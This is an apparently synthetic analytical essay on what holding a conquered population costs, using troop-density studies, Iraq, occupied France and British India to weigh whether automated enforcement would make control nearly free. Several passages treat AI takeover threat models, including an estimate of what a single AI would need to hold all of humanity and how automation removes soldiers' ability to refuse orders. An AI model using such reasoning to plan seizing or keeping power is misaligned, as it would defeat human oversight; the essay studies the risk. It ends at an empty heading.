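# The Cost of Occupation and Counterinsurgency, and Whether Automated Enforcement Would Remove It

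## What holding a conquered population requires

Military occupation is the control of a territory and its people by an outside power after conquest. The occupier keeps a force there, called a garrison, to hold the territory and enforce the occupier's demands. If part of the population takes up arms, the occupier must also fight a counterinsurgency, a war against an armed movement that lives among the people. Governments also fight counterinsurgencies against their own citizens, and much of the knowledge about occupation comes from those wars. Many people think holding a territory costs more than conquering it. Writers on artificial intelligence have recently taken an interest in the subject because cameras, software and armed robots might do a garrison's job with few people or none.

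### Winning territory and keeping it

Spending on a conquest stops when the defending army is defeated, but spending on an occupation continues every year until the occupier leaves or the population gives up resisting. If the conquest cost C and holding the territory costs H a year, the total cost of holding it exceeds the cost of conquest after C/H years. The claim that occupation costs more than conquest is therefore partly a claim about how long occupations last, and with the same yearly cost it can be false for a three-year occupation and true for a thirty-year one.

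The American war in Iraq is the usual example. *Force Ratios and Counterinsurgency*, the Dupuy Institute's review of the debate over troop numbers, recounts how the Iraqi army was quickly defeated in 2003 and an insurgency then grew during a chaotic attempt at stabilization. The U.S. Army drew a general lesson in its December 2006 counterinsurgency manual, FM 3-24. Opponents who met American forces in open battle, as in Panama in 1989 and Iraq in 1991 and 2003, lost within hours or days. Somali clans in 1993 and Iraqi insurgents from mid-2003 stayed close to civilians, which offset the American advantage in firepower and technical surveillance, and they got more of what they wanted. This is a problem for the expectation that automation would make occupation easy, since the stronger side already had the better sensors. It is less clear how far the lesson carries over, because following one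 person across a city takes different sensors from spotting a tank in a desert.

### The work of a garrison

Six jobs make up most of a garrison's work. It guards sites such as bridges, power stations and government offices. It patrols, finds opponents and punishes them. It also administers the territory, or supervises those who do, and extracts wealth as taxes, goods or labor.

*The Logic of Violence in Civil War* (2006), by the political scientist Stathis Kalyvas, gives a practical test of whether a ruler is managing all this. A government controls an area if its troops and administrators can move there safely by day and by night. Insurgents control an area if they can keep the government out around the clock, so that it cannot collect taxes or draft young men. Many people can live in areas that neither side fully controls. In much of the German-occupied Soviet Union, troops and officials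 came only now and then, to round up food, recruit forced labor or scout. A ruler who settles for that can skip most of the six jobs and just raid, but this leaves the ruler's enemies in place.

Protecting and controlling the population takes more people than hunting guerrillas does. *Force Requirements in Stability Operations* (Quinlivan, 1995) argues that the force that establishes order will almost certainly outnumber the force in the field. The article, by an analyst at the research organization RAND, shaped most later discussion. Much of the work of establishing order is ordinary policing. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Post-War Iraq*, soldiers in earlier American occupations did most of the policing at first and handed it to local police as conditions allowed.

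This literature mostly assumes a fairly benign occupier. Quinlivan, quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Force Size and Stability Operations* (2006), described the aim as giving residents enough security to manage their daily affairs and support a government of their own. A conqueror who wants only obedience and tribute could drop that aim, along with the schools and clinics, but it is hard to tell whether this would shrink the garrison much. By Quinlivan's count, India's campaign against Sikh militants in Punjab, in which critics alleged hundreds of disappearances and summary executions, still took about 115,000 soldiers and police for 20.2 million people. That is a large force, though at 5.7 per 1,000 inhabitants it is well short of what some American planners later wanted for Iraq.

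### A basic cost account

An enforcer, for the purpose of counting costs, is a soldier, a police officer or a machine doing the same work. The yearly cost of holding a population is then roughly:

yearly cost = (number of enforcers × yearly cost of each) + equipment + casualties + damage + lost output

Casualties are the occupier's own dead and wounded. Damage is whatever resistance destroys. Lost output is what people would have produced if they had not gone on strike, worked slowly, hidden their goods or fled. The occupier gains only if it extracts more than the total cost. The cost of each enforcer should also include opportunity cost, which is what that worker or machine would have produced in its best other use. *Crude Calculations* (Coe and Markowitz, 2021) uses opportunity cost to help explain why conquest became rare.

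Savings in one part of an occupation can cause losses in another. A small garrison costs less in wages, but sabotage may cancel the savings. A brutal garrison may suppress sabotage but frighten people away from their work. An occupier can therefore conclude little from a cut in one cost until it knows how the cut affects the rest.

Planners estimate the number of enforcers needed in two ways. Force density is the number of soldiers and police per 1,000 inhabitants, and force ratio is the number per insurgent. Quinlivan favored density. He wrote that the number of soldiers a government needs has very little to do with the number of guerrillas, because the main work is to protect and control the population, and that work grows with the population. The U.S. Army's manual also favored density, rejecting the old rule of 10 or 15 soldiers per insurgent and describing 20 per 1,000 residents as the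 density that many consider the minimum.

Iraq had about 25 million people in 2003, so 20 enforcers per thousand residents would have meant a force of 500,000. The Dupuy Institute reports that Quinlivan himself gave this estimate of the foreign troops needed that year. With a force that size, every $10,000 in the yearly cost of an enforcer would add $5 billion to the yearly bill. *The Numbers Racket* (The American Interest, 2006) records that General Eric Shinseki, the Army's chief of staff, gave the Senate a similar but vaguer figure of "several hundred thousand soldiers" on February 25, 2003. Paul Wolfowitz, the deputy secretary of defense, publicly dismissed Shinseki's estimate.

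According to Downsizing Government's *Rightsizing U.S. Ground Forces*, the United States had about 150,000 troops in Iraq when Baghdad fell, or 6 per 1,000 inhabitants, which was enough to take the country. That summer, Dobbins, Quinlivan and colleagues (2003) warned in *RAND Review* that troop levels in Iraq and Afghanistan fell short of what earlier stabilizations had required. Nearly four years later, the density had hardly changed. Krause (2007), in *Troop Levels in Stability Operations*, counted 169,000 coalition troops, or 6.3 per 1,000. These figures don't prove that another 350,000 soldiers would have prevented the insurgency. The troop-density rule rests on a small set of past cases, which Quinlivan called "suggestive rather than definitive".

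The U.S. Army's manual counts local soldiers and police toward its ratio of 20 per 1,000 residents, so an occupier of Iraq that could recruit half its force locally would have had to send 250,000 people instead of 500,000.

Holding a population also requires rotating troops. Soldiers go home to rest and retrain, so an army needs several for each one it keeps in place. Quinlivan calculated that if a third of a force is away on six-month tours, each soldier gets only twelve months between tours. He estimated that sustaining just over 10 soldiers per 1,000 residents in a city of one million could take about a quarter of the U.S. Army's regular infantry battalions in 1995. A machine garrison, meaning the sensors, software and robots that would replace a human occupying force, would need power, spare parts and repair, but no home leave.

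### Finding opponents

A French general in Spain complained in 1810 that the great difficulty was finding the guerrillas, not fighting them. Kalyvas, who quotes him, calls this the identification problem and gives figures from Vietnam. The CIA estimated that fewer than 1 percent of nearly 2 million small-unit operations in 1966–68 made contact with the insurgents. In one month of 1964, there were 59,996 minor operations and 451 contacts. Even a small insurgency can be expensive to defeat. Peru spent more than $10 million in 1965 to defeat about a hundred poorly armed guerrillas, or some $100,000 each.

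Fighters are hard to identify, partly because they can pass as civilians. A Pakistani officer who served in Bangladesh described how a rebel could throw his gun into a field and start working like any farmer. A fighter's neighbors often know who he is but keep quiet out of sympathy or fear.

Garrisons grow with the population largely because an occupying army can't tell who the militants are. A journalist once asked an Indian officer in Kashmir how many militants remained, and he said very few. Asked why the government then kept half a million men there, he replied, "Because you don't know who they are." An army that did know could match its numbers to the militants, plus whatever it needed to guard sites. Automation might therefore save the most labor by improving identification. But a count of troops leaves out the burden of false positives, innocent people whom a detection system flags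 as threats. A person or a machine has to check each one, and a wrongful arrest can turn a bystander into an opponent.

Punishment depends on the same information. To punish the people who actually resisted, a ruler has to know in detail who did what, and a later chapter of *The Logic of Violence in Civil War* argues that the most effective way to learn this is to get individuals to denounce others. Rulers who lack this knowledge often punish whole villages or groups. *The Paradox of Terrorism in Civil War*, also by Kalyvas, argues that they do so because indiscriminate violence takes far fewer resources than selective violence, even though it commonly backfires. Cheap, accurate surveillance would narrow that gap and let rulers punish more precisely, which might make repression both less bloody and more effective.

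### Why rulers rely on collaborators

For most of history, such knowledge has come from collaborators, members of the ruled population who help the ruler govern, by choice or under pressure. Besides informers, they include clerks, tax collectors, interpreters, chiefs and local soldiers. Historians are uneasy about the word "collaborator" because French and German readers associate it with the Nazi occupation, and Bührer, Eichmann and colleagues, in *Cooperation and Empire*, prefer "cooperation" for most cases. But they cite with agreement the historians Jane Burbank and Frederick Cooper, who argue that empires could never send out enough governors, generals and tax collectors and so depended on the skills and authority of the people they had conquered.

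Local collaborators reduce the cost of occupation because they know the language and the families, and they usually cost less than foreign soldiers. Using a U.S. Army database of more than 100 conflicts, Goode (2010) found in *A Historical Basis for Force Requirements in Counterinsurgency* that the larger the local share of the security forces, the smaller the total force required.

Local helpers also have leverage. Marcum's *To Dictate the Peace* (2015) treats occupation as a principal-agent problem, in which a boss depends on a subordinate with interests of his own. Here the subordinate is the occupied country's elite, and much depends on what that elite would lose by complying. The historian Ronald Robinson went further and argued that collaborators helped to create empires, preserve them and eventually dissolve them. Bührer and colleagues add that in the late nineteenth century colonial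 states replaced chiefs and other traditional intermediaries with bureaucracies and lost touch with their subjects, which prepared the way for decolonization. That precedent is awkward for anyone who plans to replace local helpers with automated enforcement, although a modern sensor network could observe much more of daily life than a colonial bureaucracy did.

Liberman (1993) contends in *The Spoils of Conquest* that ruthless invaders can compel defeated industrial societies to cooperate politically and economically. But a ruler needs people to carry out this coercion, so it depends on its own enforcers as well as on the conquered. Kulveit and colleagues point out in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a paper on how AI could erode human influence, that police and soldiers can refuse an order or stand aside while a government falls. Automating them would weaken both checks. *AI-Enabled Coups*,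 an analysis of how a small group could seize power with AI, makes the same point about dictators, who today need soldiers, civil servants and a workforce. Both works are mainly about a state's control of its own citizens, but the logic applies at least as well to a foreign garrison.

### Four claims inside "nearly free"

Automated enforcement means using sensors, software and robots to watch people, identify offenders and compel obedience with little human labor. The idea that it would make control nearly free combines four separate claims.

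1. Machines can do the tasks. This has to hold for all six. A camera network may find a saboteur, but something still has to arrest him, guard the substation and keep the water running.
2. The machines cost little. The price includes power, repair, the replacement of whatever people smash, and the opportunity cost of robots that could have been building something.
3. They need no human cooperation. The ruler can do without informers and local clerks, and also without soldiers or technicians of its own who might refuse.
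4. Resistance does not move elsewhere. The move of resistance from a blocked form, place or target to another is displacement. People who can no longer plant bombs may strike, work badly or go after the machines, and the cost then reappears as damage or lost output.

Each of these can be false while the others are true. Robots might do every job without human help, yet cost more than the territory yields. They might be cheap and obey orders, yet the population might produce almost nothing. Control could also become much cheaper without becoming free, and a ruler who halves the yearly cost can hold twice as many people for the same money.

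The most extreme version of the question is whether a single AI could hold all of humanity at negligible cost. At 20 enforcers per 1,000 inhabitants, a world of about eight billion people would require some 160 million enforcers. Insurgents try to outlast the patience of the occupier's public, as the U.S. Army's manual explains, but an AI would have no voters and no human soldiers to lose. It would still face other costs. Robots on guard duty cannot do other work, and if the AI still needed people to run mines, power plants or chip factories, it would lose output whenever they stopped working. Whether the total is negligible depends on how much else the AI owns, since an expense that would ruin a state could be trivial for a system that controlled most of the world's industry.

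## How many troops occupations have needed

### Where the figure of 20 came from

The figure of 20 soldiers and police per 1,000 inhabitants rests largely on two British campaigns that each had about that ratio. Quinlivan counted just over 111,000 in the forces that fought communist guerrillas in Malaya in 1952, for a population of 5.5 million. In Northern Ireland he counted about 32,000 for 1.6 million people, a level that Britain kept up for more than 25 years.

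His other cases had much lower troop densities. In 1965 the United States sent 24,000 troops to the Dominican Republic to head off a civil war, or 6.6 per 1,000 inhabitants. The U.S. Constabulary, which policed most of the American zone of Germany after the Second World War, had one constable for every 450 Germans, or 2.2 per 1,000, about the density of police officers in the United States. A United Nations mission to Cambodia had the same density, but it had no presence of its own outside the large towns and could not plausibly have coerced anyone. Quinlivan warned that not all of these operations succeeded.

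The U.S. Army's 2006 manual made the figure of 20 troops per 1,000 residents famous. It described 20 as a commonly accepted minimum and gave 20 to 25 as the range of most recommendations. Goode thinks the range came from Quinlivan's British cases and from the peacekeeping forces in Bosnia and Kosovo, which reached 20 to 25. For *Force Sizing for Stability Operations*, an Institute for Defense Analyses study for the Pentagon, Kneece, Adesnik and colleagues (2010) asked the manual's writers what they had meant. The writers replied that they had needed some benchmark, but that the research was too uncertain for a firmer endorsement. Journalists and politicians mostly dropped the hedge and quoted 20 per 1,000 as the manual's own recommendation.

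McGrath (2006), in *Boots on the Ground*, studied a different set of seven operations, made up of the American war in the Philippines from 1899 to 1901, the postwar occupations of Germany, Austria and Japan, the Malayan campaign, and the missions in Bosnia and Kosovo. According to Kneece and colleagues, he used their average troop density to recommend a figure in the low teens per 1,000 inhabitants. He also looked at American city police departments and suggested setting aside 4.1 soldiers per 1,000 inhabitants for police work. But three of the seven operations took place in countries that had already surrendered, and Goode warns against mixing these with insurgencies, because Germans after 1945 offered essentially no resistance. Most people would also call McGrath's cases successes, so their average can't show that failed operations had fewer troops.

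### What larger datasets found

The database Goode used came from the Center for Army Analysis, a U.S. Army research agency, and has yearly figures for conflicts since 1945. He also concluded from it that a force has to grow with the intensity of the insurgency as well as with the population. If he is right, no single density can be a good rule, since 20 troops per 1,000 residents could be more than enough in a quiet province but far too few in a violent one.

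Kneece and colleagues took 41 counterinsurgencies from the same database and tested whether force density predicted the outcome. They used logistic regression, a method that fits a curve to yes-or-no outcomes and gives a probability for each value of the predictor. Their curve is:

probability of avoiding military defeat = 1 / (1 + e^(0.766 − 0.047 × D))

Here D is the force density in the area of fighting. The probability is 50 percent at 16 per 1,000, 54 percent at 20 and 75 percent at 40. The team concluded that 20 was a fair minimum and that a government wanting high confidence of success might need 40 to 50.

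The formula gives an odd result when D is zero: a government with no soldiers or police would still have a 32 percent chance of avoiding defeat. In the cases behind the curve, the risk of defeat seems to drop sharply at about 20 enforcers per 1,000 inhabitants rather than falling steadily. Counterinsurgents lost 10 of the 16 campaigns in which they had fewer than 20 per 1,000, and 4 of the 25 in which they had more. Above 20, extra troops seem to have made little difference. In the team's case table, counterinsurgents lost one of the nine campaigns between 20 and 40 per 1,000 and three of the 16 above 40.

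Kneece and colleagues nevertheless argue for 40, citing a success rate of only 50 percent between 20 and 40, against 83 percent at 40 and above. This evidence is rather thin because the two percentages don't seem to measure the same thing. The 50 percent fits the table only as a rough share of outright wins, while the 83 percent counts every campaign that did not end in defeat.

The team acknowledged that even its main result is fragile. The relationship between troop density and outcome is statistically significant only if analysts count just the people in the area of fighting, treat indecisive wars as successes, and classify as indecisive several wars that many other researchers call defeats.

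For a conqueror, the study's most important choice was to count indecisive wars as successes. These include Algeria from 1954 to 1962, Angola and Mozambique, where the colonial army largely beat the insurgents and the colonial power then left. That definition is reasonable for a planner who wants to know whether an army will lose in the field. But a conqueror wants to keep the territory, and France lost Algeria with 57 soldiers and police per 1,000 inhabitants. When the team counted only outright wins as successes, density no longer predicted the outcome (p = 0.25). If density made no difference to winning, a link at least this strong would still appear about one time in four.

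Other research groups got a different answer. According to Kneece and colleagues, Andrew Hossack of Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory found that force ratio mattered and that density had no significant effect. Justine Blaho and Lisa Kaiser of the Center for Army Analysis found the same, though the effect of force ratio was smaller. Two teams working from the Center's data disagreed about which measure matters.

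Hossack estimated that quadrupling the force ratio doubles the odds of success. If that pattern held over a wide range, going from an even chance to a 75 percent chance, which triples the odds, would take about nine times as many troops per insurgent. On the Institute's curve, the same improvement would take two and a half times the troop density. The difference matters to an occupier's budget, but the data can't settle which estimate is right.

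Three other datasets also give little support to a fixed density. A RAND study using Martin Libicki's database of 89 insurgencies since the Second World War identified force ratio as a major influence but did not test for statistical significance. The Dupuy Institute studied 83 cases and found that force ratio mattered together with the cause for which the insurgents were fighting. Friedman (2011), in *Manpower and Counterinsurgency*, assembled data on 171 campaigns and found no threshold of troop density that planners could rely on.

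Force ratio is hard to measure because nobody knows how many insurgents there were. Most historical figures are guesses by the other side, and it is unclear whether to count a teenager who takes money to bury one bomb, or a woman who smuggles supplies. In half the cases that the Center for Army Analysis and Hossack's laboratory both covered, their estimates of insurgent strength differ by a factor of two. Populations are much easier to count, which is a practical reason to use density even if it predicts outcomes poorly.

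### Malaya counted five ways

The figure of 20 is based on two campaigns, one of which is Malaya. Malaya's force density depends heavily on who counts as an enforcer and which inhabitants count as the population. The first four rows below use Quinlivan's numbers, and the last uses those of Kneece and colleagues.

| Enforcers | Population | Density per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Regular soldiers, about 40,000 | Whole country, 5.5 million | 7 |
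| Soldiers and regular police, about 70,000 | Whole country | 13 |
| Soldiers, regular police and special constables, about 111,000 | Whole country | 20 |
| All of these and the Home Guard, about 321,000 | Whole country | 58 |
| Soldiers and police, about 106,000 | Without the Malay majority, 2.75 million | 39 |

All of these figures are defensible. Many members of the Home Guard were unarmed or inactive at any given time, so 58 is too high as a measure of effort, but leaving them out ignores a lot of watching and guarding. Kneece and colleagues left the Malay majority out of their calculation because the insurgents had almost no influence among them. But someone still had to guard the bridges and police stations in Malay districts, and that work was part of the effort of holding the country.

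Local soldiers and police can make up most of a force, as they did in Iraq. In July 2007, at the height of the American troop increase known as the surge, there were 19.9 soldiers and police per 1,000 Iraqis, or 22.6 excluding the three Kurdish provinces, which saw almost no violence. But Iraqi soldiers and police outnumbered foreign soldiers 1.7 to 1, so there were only about 7 foreign soldiers per 1,000 Iraqis. Two years earlier the total density had been 13.2. Kneece and colleagues attribute the rise mainly to Iraqi recruits, although the surge is usually remembered for its American reinforcements.

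The rule doesn't fit individual cities neatly either. In Ramadi, with about 7 American and Iraqi troops and police per 1,000 residents, insurgent attacks rose in the winter of 2005. In Tal Afar, with 29 per 1,000, they fell by 54 percent. In Al Qaim, with 16 per 1,000, they fell by more than 70 percent. Kneece and colleagues list these cities as evidence that a force needs more than 20 per 1,000, but Al Qaim had fewer than that and saw the largest drop.

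Some of the underlying numbers are also questionable. One of the team's tables gives 91 per 1,000 for the Vietnam War and 43 for Peru's war against the insurgents of the 1980s and 1990s, while another gives 63 and 12.

### Why the slope is hard to read

Governments tend to send more troops to wars that are going badly, so a large force is often a sign of a strong enemy. Similarly, patients in intensive care die more often than patients on ordinary wards because they are sicker, even though intensive care helps them. Kneece and colleagues note that developed countries tend to send combat forces only after other kinds of help have failed, which would make troops look less useful than they are.

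Other biases make troops look more useful than they are. Goode points out that force levels often keep rising for a while after an insurgency is largely defeated. Most comparisons use the peak size of the force, so they can include soldiers who arrived after the war was mostly won. Problems such as corruption or a lack of money may also both keep a government's army small and cause it to lose. More soldiers might not have saved it if those problems remained.

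A high troop density in a war zone may partly reflect an army's success in containing the enemy. If an army confines an insurgency to one district, few people live in the area of fighting, so the same number of soldiers gives a much higher density. In Dhofar, a region of Oman, 13,500 troops come to 15 per 1,000 people over the whole country but 270 per 1,000 over the 50,000 people in the war zone. Kneece and colleagues say that they excluded only places clearly outside the conflict, which limits the problem, but their result still depends on this exclusion.

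Researchers also disagree about who won. Kneece and colleagues compared the scores that five research groups gave to 36 conflicts. All five groups agreed on only 11, one dissented on 12, and they were divided on the other 13. The wars in Vietnam and Algeria are typical, since historians still argue over whether the stronger army lost militarily or its government lost politically. With only 41 cases, a few changed scores can reverse a finding.

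Finally, a headcount gives the same weight to a village guard, a conscript and a commando. A Marine colonel told Kneece and colleagues that an Afghan army unit needed about one American or equivalent soldier for every three Afghans to succeed. In Ramadi, an infantry company commander said that his force was too small to convince residents it would stay, and that as soon as the soldiers left, insurgents came back to punish those who had helped. In that account, a continuous presence matters a great deal, and troop counts don't record it. Machines might be unusually good at staying in place, but residents would also need to believe that the machines could protect them.

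### Outside powers and home governments

Sorting the 41 campaigns studied by Kneece and colleagues by who led the fight gives a very lopsided result. Below, colonial powers and invading armies count as outside powers, while Russia in Chechnya, Britain in Northern Ireland and the sultan's forces in Dhofar count as home governments.

| Who led the fight | Campaigns | Won | Indecisive | Lost | Median density per 1,000 |
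|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside power | 20 | 4 | 8 | 8 | 37 |
| Home government | 21 | 14 | 1 | 6 | 27 |

Outside powers had more enforcers per inhabitant and did much worse. Some cases are debatable, but moving Chechnya and Northern Ireland to the other row would still leave outside powers with only 6 wins in 23 campaigns. In the team's own regression, which held density and several other factors constant, forces made up largely of troops from developed countries were also less likely to avoid defeat, a statistically significant difference. Kneece and colleagues suggest that Western soldiers face cultural barriers and that people may see them as occupiers.

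Even the four victories by outside powers, in Cyprus, Kenya, Malaya and Hungary, look less solid from a conqueror's point of view. Britain gave the first three independence between 1957 and 1963. After crushing the 1956 revolt, the Soviet Union controlled Hungary for more than thirty years through a Hungarian communist government. All 20 outside powers had given up ruling the territory by 1999.

The sample is poor evidence that a foreign ruler can't hold a hostile people for long. An outside power can go home, while a home government usually has nowhere to go and may fight much longer. The difference in results may therefore reflect how much each government had at stake as well as how the people felt about foreigners. An occupier that never intended to leave might do better than these figures suggest.

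The sample also leaves out several rulers who stayed. Kneece and colleagues started with 102 conflicts in the Army's database. They kept a conflict if the database had enough information on troops and an academic dataset classed it as an insurgency, which required guerrilla methods and at least 1,000 battle deaths. The 102 include Soviet Ukraine from 1944 to 1954 and Tibet from 1956 to 1974, where Moscow and Beijing kept control, but neither is among the 41 in the sample. The team also dropped Western Sahara, most of which Morocco still holds, as an extreme outlier because Morocco had 655 soldiers there per 1,000 inhabitants. Hungary is in the sample only because the team added it by hand.

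Outside powers held both Hungary and Western Sahara for decades, with 17 troops per 1,000 inhabitants in Hungary and 655 in Western Sahara, so it is hard to believe that any single density is required. The threshold of 1,000 battle deaths also excludes occupations in which people were too frightened to fight back. The datasets mostly show the force needed to defeat people who have already taken up arms, so they probably overstate what an occupier needs if it can prevent armed resistance from starting.

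### The labor a machine garrison would have to replace

For planning purposes, Kneece and colleagues also fitted a straight line through 30 campaigns that did not end in defeat. The full set gives:

troops = 0.0223 × population + 48,483

Because of the constant, the density given by the formula falls as the population grows, from about 38 soldiers and police per 1,000 people in a population of 3 million to 24 per 1,000 in a population of 30 million, or roughly 720,000 in total. The line was fitted without any failed campaigns and treats each successful force as the right size, though a smaller one might have done as well in some cases. It accounts for only 45 percent of the variation in force size, and the team put the uncertainty in its projections at a factor of two or more.

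The occupier's own combat troops would be a minority of such a force. Kneece and colleagues assume that 60 percent of the force is local, based on recent wars and the historical record. They also found that the United States needed about as many support personnel as combat troops in Iraq and Afghanistan. If the whole foreign contingent divides the same way, the 720,000 would consist of about 430,000 local soldiers and police, 145,000 foreign support staff and 145,000 foreign combat troops. Robots that replaced only the foreign combat troops would take over about a fifth of the jobs. Larger savings would require machines that also did the work of local police and of the people who move supplies and repair equipment.

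These totals don't translate directly into a number of machines. Staffing a guard post for all 168 hours of the week takes three people working 56 hours each, while one reliable machine could do it alone. But one police officer can question a witness, search a house and calm an argument on the same afternoon, and replacing that officer might take several machines. The historical counts record how many people were in the force but include little about how many hours they spent on each task.

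The counts show that occupations need far fewer troops when they meet little resistance. At the Constabulary's density in Germany, 2.2 per 1,000, a population of 30 million would need about 66,000 enforcers, less than a tenth of the 720,000 that the formula gives for a country with an insurgency. The Constabulary had the rest of the U.S. Army behind it and a defeated population that had largely stopped fighting, so an occupier can't get the same result just by sending fewer people. But the gap suggests that surveillance could save more labor by deterring an insurgency than by replacing soldiers during one.

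## What occupations have cost and yielded

An occupation's profit depends on how many troops it takes, what each of them costs, and how much the territory produces. The United States occupied Iraq, a poor country, with an expensive army, and would have lost money even if it had confiscated everything Iraqis made. Germany held France with a small, cheap garrison and took more than a third of French output in most years.

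### The bill for Iraq

The United States spent far more on holding Iraq than on taking it. Amy Belasco of the Congressional Research Service estimated that the war cost the United States about $815 billion through 2014. Roughly $50 billion of this fell in the 2003 fiscal year, which ended that September and so covered most of the build-up, the invasion and the first months of occupation. Even if the invasion had cost that full amount, it would have accounted for about 6 percent of the total. The war cost more than $90 billion a year on average from 2004 to 2011, so the cost of holding Iraq overtook the cost of conquering it after about six months. Most American deaths also came during the occupation, with about 140 of the roughly 4,500 troops who died in the war killed before May 1, 2003, when President George W. Bush announced the end of major combat.

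These figures make the invasion look cheap because they include only spending on top of the normal defense budget. The United States had already paid for the tanks, aircraft and training that won the war in a few weeks. Its defense budget was about $400 billion in 2003. Counting all of that as a cost of the invasion would be too much, since the army would have existed anyway, but even then the cost of holding Iraq would have passed the cost of taking it within five years.

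*The Three Trillion Dollar War* (2008), by the economist Joseph Stiglitz and the budget expert Linda Bilmes, gives a much larger total because it adds lifetime care for wounded veterans, the replacement of worn-out equipment, interest on the war debt, and harm to the American economy, including part of the rise in oil prices. The oil item is the easiest to dispute, because oil prices rose for many reasons in those years. The cost of veterans' care is harder to dispute, and most of it comes from the occupation, when most of the wounds occurred.

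The United States was not trying to make money from Iraq, and spent some $60 billion rebuilding it. A conqueror could have skipped the rebuilding and taken the oil, but would still have lost money for several years. In 2005 the war cost the United States about $85 billion, while Iraq's whole economy produced about $50 billion.

### How Germany profited from France

Liberman (1996), in *Does Conquest Pay?*, makes the best-known case that occupations can be profitable. He studied five occupations of industrial societies: Belgium and Luxembourg in the First World War, the Ruhr and Rhineland in 1923–24, the Japanese empire, Nazi-occupied western Europe, and Soviet-dominated eastern Europe. He concluded that whether an occupation was profitable depended largely on the occupier's ruthlessness. Brooks (1999), in *The Globalization of Production and the Changing Benefits of Conquest*, notes that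 Liberman found no significant profit in Belgium or in the first phase of the Ruhr occupation, and that Liberman attributed both results to the occupiers' lack of ruthlessness.

France under German occupation is the clearest example of a profit. White, in *The Long Shadow of Vichy*, gives the payments that Germany collected each year:

| Year | Payments (billions of francs) | Share of French output |
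|---|---|---|
| 1940 | 81.6 | 19.5% |
| 1941 | 144.3 | 36.8% |
| 1942 | 156.7 | 36.9% |
| 1943 | 273.6 | 55.5% |
| 1944 | 206.3 | 27.9% |

Germany occupied France from partway through 1940 until partway through 1944. White estimates that France's payments to Germany, adjusted for inflation, totaled 111 percent of its 1939 output, or 147 percent including looted goods. The victors of 1815 demanded 18 to 21 percent of a year's output from France, and Germany demanded 25 percent in 1871. After the First World War, the victors demanded 83 percent from Germany, which never paid in full.

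The real value of the French payments was probably somewhat lower than 111 percent. Occhino, Oosterlinck and White (2006), in *How Occupied France Financed Its Own Exploitation in World War II*, adjusted for inflation with official prices, which probably rose more slowly than the prices people actually paid. The yearly shares in the table may also be too high, because the output figures leave out a black market that may have reached 15 to 20 percent of the economy. Even after a generous correction, Germany took a very large share of French output.

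Germany mostly bought French goods with money it collected from France, rather than seizing them by force. Under the armistice, France had to pay 20 million Reichsmarks, or 400 million francs, a day. The French central bank credited this sum to a German account, which German officials used to buy weapons, trucks, food and other goods from French sellers. The French finance inspector Arnoult later wrote that the Germans always paid properly, but "with the money that they stole from us". German officials also fixed an exchange rate that overvalued the Reichsmark by at least 50 percent, which made French goods very cheap for German soldiers and importers. The French government tried to limit inflation by raising taxes and selling bonds. Over the whole occupation, taxes covered 30 percent of the payments, bonds 36 percent and newly created money 34 percent.

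This method needs few enforcers. A farmer who gets paid for his wheat has little reason to hide it, and the cost falls on taxpayers and savers who may never deal with a German. But price controls and rationing pushed many sellers onto the black market. In *Paying for Hitler's War*, Scherner and White put clandestine production in the Netherlands at about 20 to 25 percent of farm output, but judge that it did not greatly impede the occupiers.

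Germany's own garrison in France seems to have been very small. Wilson Quarterly (2008), summarizing research by Occhino and his coauthors, reports that fewer than 40,000 unfit and overage Germans administered all of France until the Allies threatened a landing in 1943. France had about 40 million people, so the garrison was about 1 per 1,000 inhabitants, compared with the 20 per 1,000 that the U.S. Army's manual made famous. Contributors to an anonymous history forum thread, *Were there really only 40,000 German troops in France in Spring 1942?* (2021), object that the figure leaves out police, naval and air force personnel, and combat units that also fought the Resistance. The thread is weak evidence, but the objection is plausible. Even a garrison ten times as large would have been only 10 per 1,000, half the manual's density.

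France's occupation payments to Germany were far higher than a garrison of 40,000 men could have cost. In early 1942 France was paying 15 million Reichsmarks a day, or 375 Reichsmarks per man. Scherner and White cite research showing that Germany spent a considerable share of the money on the war against the Soviet Union.

Occupied Europe as a whole contributed heavily to Germany's war effort. By Scherner and White's account, funds from abroad covered a quarter to a third of Germany's war costs, and foreign labor was worth about another 10 percent of its war spending. France and the Netherlands each delivered between a third and a half of their industrial output, and by 1943 half of French workers were working for the German war effort. Occhino and colleagues cite the historian Alan Milward's earlier estimate that the occupied countries yielded 40 percent as much revenue as Germany's own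 taxes, and that France provided 42 percent of this. By that estimate, France alone yielded about a sixth as much as Germany's own taxes.

The occupation cost Germany little mainly because the French state did most of the policing and administration. Its leaders expected Britain to surrender and Germany to dominate Europe, so they thought cooperation was essential. French police carried out roundups, French finance ministers sold the bonds, and Marshal Pétain's prestige helped keep the public passive. White says Germany therefore needed few troops to keep control. An occupier that people expect to leave would probably get much less help.

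Four years of occupation don't show that Germany could have gone on collecting at this rate. The daily ration fell from 2,500 calories in 1939 to 1,200 at its lowest, and French output shrank, which Liberman attributes to a shortage of raw materials rather than to resistance. Occhino and colleagues estimate that the payments cost the French as much as a 16 percent cut in consumption for twenty years. Germany lost the war before most of that burden fell due, but a permanent ruler would have had a poorer France and received lower payments.

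Ruthlessness alone doesn't explain the profit either. German rule was far more brutal in Poland, Ukraine and Yugoslavia than in France, but western Europeans contributed much more per person to the German war economy. Liberman attributes this partly to the greater productivity of western economies. In Denmark, where Germany had different political aims, only about a tenth of industrial output went to Germany, although the Danish economy was also advanced.

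### Cheap rule in British India

Britain ruled India for much longer than Germany ruled France, and with even fewer of its own people relative to the population. Around 1900 the Indian Civil Service, which ran the government, had about a thousand senior officials for nearly 300 million people. The army had about 75,000 British and 150,000 Indian soldiers, together about 0.75 per 1,000 inhabitants. Including police and village watchmen would raise the total a good deal, but nearly all of them were Indian. Princes who accepted British supremacy governed about a fifth of the population.

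The costs fell mostly on Indians. Their taxes paid for the army, including the British regiments stationed in India, and for the pensions of British officials who had gone home. A soldier recruited in Punjab cost much less than one shipped from Britain. Britain therefore paid little each year, even though India was poor. This makes India a better precedent for cheap rule than France, which was unusually rich.

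Britain's dependence on Indian soldiers nearly ended its rule in India in 1857, when much of the Bengal army mutinied. Britain then raised the British share of the army from about one soldier in six to about one in three, which cost more but gave it a force it could trust more. Gandhi based his strategy on the same dependence. He wrote in 1909, "The English have not taken India; we have given it to them." A machine garrison would be worth more to such a ruler than the wages of the local soldiers it replaced, because the ruler would also no longer need a large body of more expensive troops to guard against mutiny.

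### Objections to Liberman

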